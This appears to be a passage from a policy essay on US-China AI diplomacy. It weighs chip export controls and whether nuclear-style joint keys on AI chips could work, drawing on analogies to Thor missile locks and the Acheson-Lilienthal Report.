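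The Taiwanese newspaper group UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had taken place or that the incident channel was working. The two governments have agreed to notification, the shallowest degree of sharing, but there is no public evidence that they have begun to practise it. They have discussed exchanging testing methods, and neither has publicly offered the other a key. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

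The dispute over chips is one reason. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue for Washington, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council. On 4 December, a Chinese spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

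Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had suggested in May that the governments discuss chips separately from AI to improve the atmosphere. This is sensible, but the subjects may be hard to separate because the AI dialogue began inside the trade talks and both involve the same officials. The JDEC did not survive after Obama and Medvedev similarly tied it to a larger dispute over missile defence.

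### Why AI is harder to lock

The keys on Thor controlled a particular missile and warhead. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies them to unlocked chips can run the model without the key. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a one-terabyte drive. A joint key would therefore have to control most of the chips that can run or train such models, not just the computers that hold one copy. It would also do nothing about models whose developers had already published the weights.

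AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how often people use it. A nuclear weapon can deter for decades without anyone unlocking it, so a PAL has little effect on ordinary life. Data centres run all the time, so every mistaken refusal would delay somebody's work, and a rival that withheld chip licences in a crisis could disable services the other country depended on. The governments could let chips keep running after a licence expired, but then refusing to renew it would have no effect. They could instead limit the key to new training runs, which would be less disruptive but would leave existing models uncontrolled.

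Neither government would be likely to let the other switch off AI that its own armed forces were using. But if they exempted military data centres, each would suspect the other of using them for forbidden training, and the exemption would cover some of the uses they feared most.

AI keyholders would handle requests every year, so they could find out early whether their rules were practical. The British and American governments never learned how their arrangement for Thor missiles would work under pressure, because no officer from either country ever turned a key to launch an armed Thor in war.

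Ownership also differs, because the American government owns its nuclear weapons, so Kennedy could order locks for them, while private companies own most American frontier models and the data centres that run them. Under a voluntary White House accord, six of these companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to meet minimum standards for internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These controls remain national, and a company that agreed to an American auditor might well go to court over a Chinese veto. Governments would probably need legislation to impose such a veto. They would also have to decide who would pay if a mistaken refusal cost a company a billion-dollar training run. A much smaller question of liability helped to keep the JDEC from opening.

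AI's hardware makes it easier to control in some ways. Belfield points out that only one to three companies perform many of the steps in making advanced chips, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He also estimates that the largest training run of 2030 could use as much power as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide. But smaller quantities of chips already escape control. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, according to Anews.

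Each data centre would still be in one country, whoever held the keys. American designers intended PALs to delay a thief until troops could recover the weapon. A joint AI key would have to resist the government that owned the building, which would have all the time it needed and its own chip engineers. If that government broke the lock or replaced the chips' instructions with its own, the rival could do little except notice and respond.

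The rival might not have long to respond. Again assuming about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 100,000 unlocked chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Belfield says governments had begun to require extra scrutiny for runs of that size. Turning the result into a useful weapon would take longer, but the rival might still have much less warning than the year Baruch thought a state could need to make a bomb after seizing an atomic plant.

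The United States and China could each keep some of their chips on the other's territory as security, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed to spread atomic plants among countries. They are moving in the opposite direction, and the United States is restricting China's access even to rented chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy under licence, while it built its own.

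Anews reports that Alibaba was training its next main model on its own chips and that DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei chips. This makes an American chip licence less useful for controlling Chinese AI. It also means that each country would have to trust locks on chips the other had designed and built. Chinese officials could suspect a hidden switch in an American lock, as Pakistani officials did, and American officials could suspect that a Chinese chip could run without either key.
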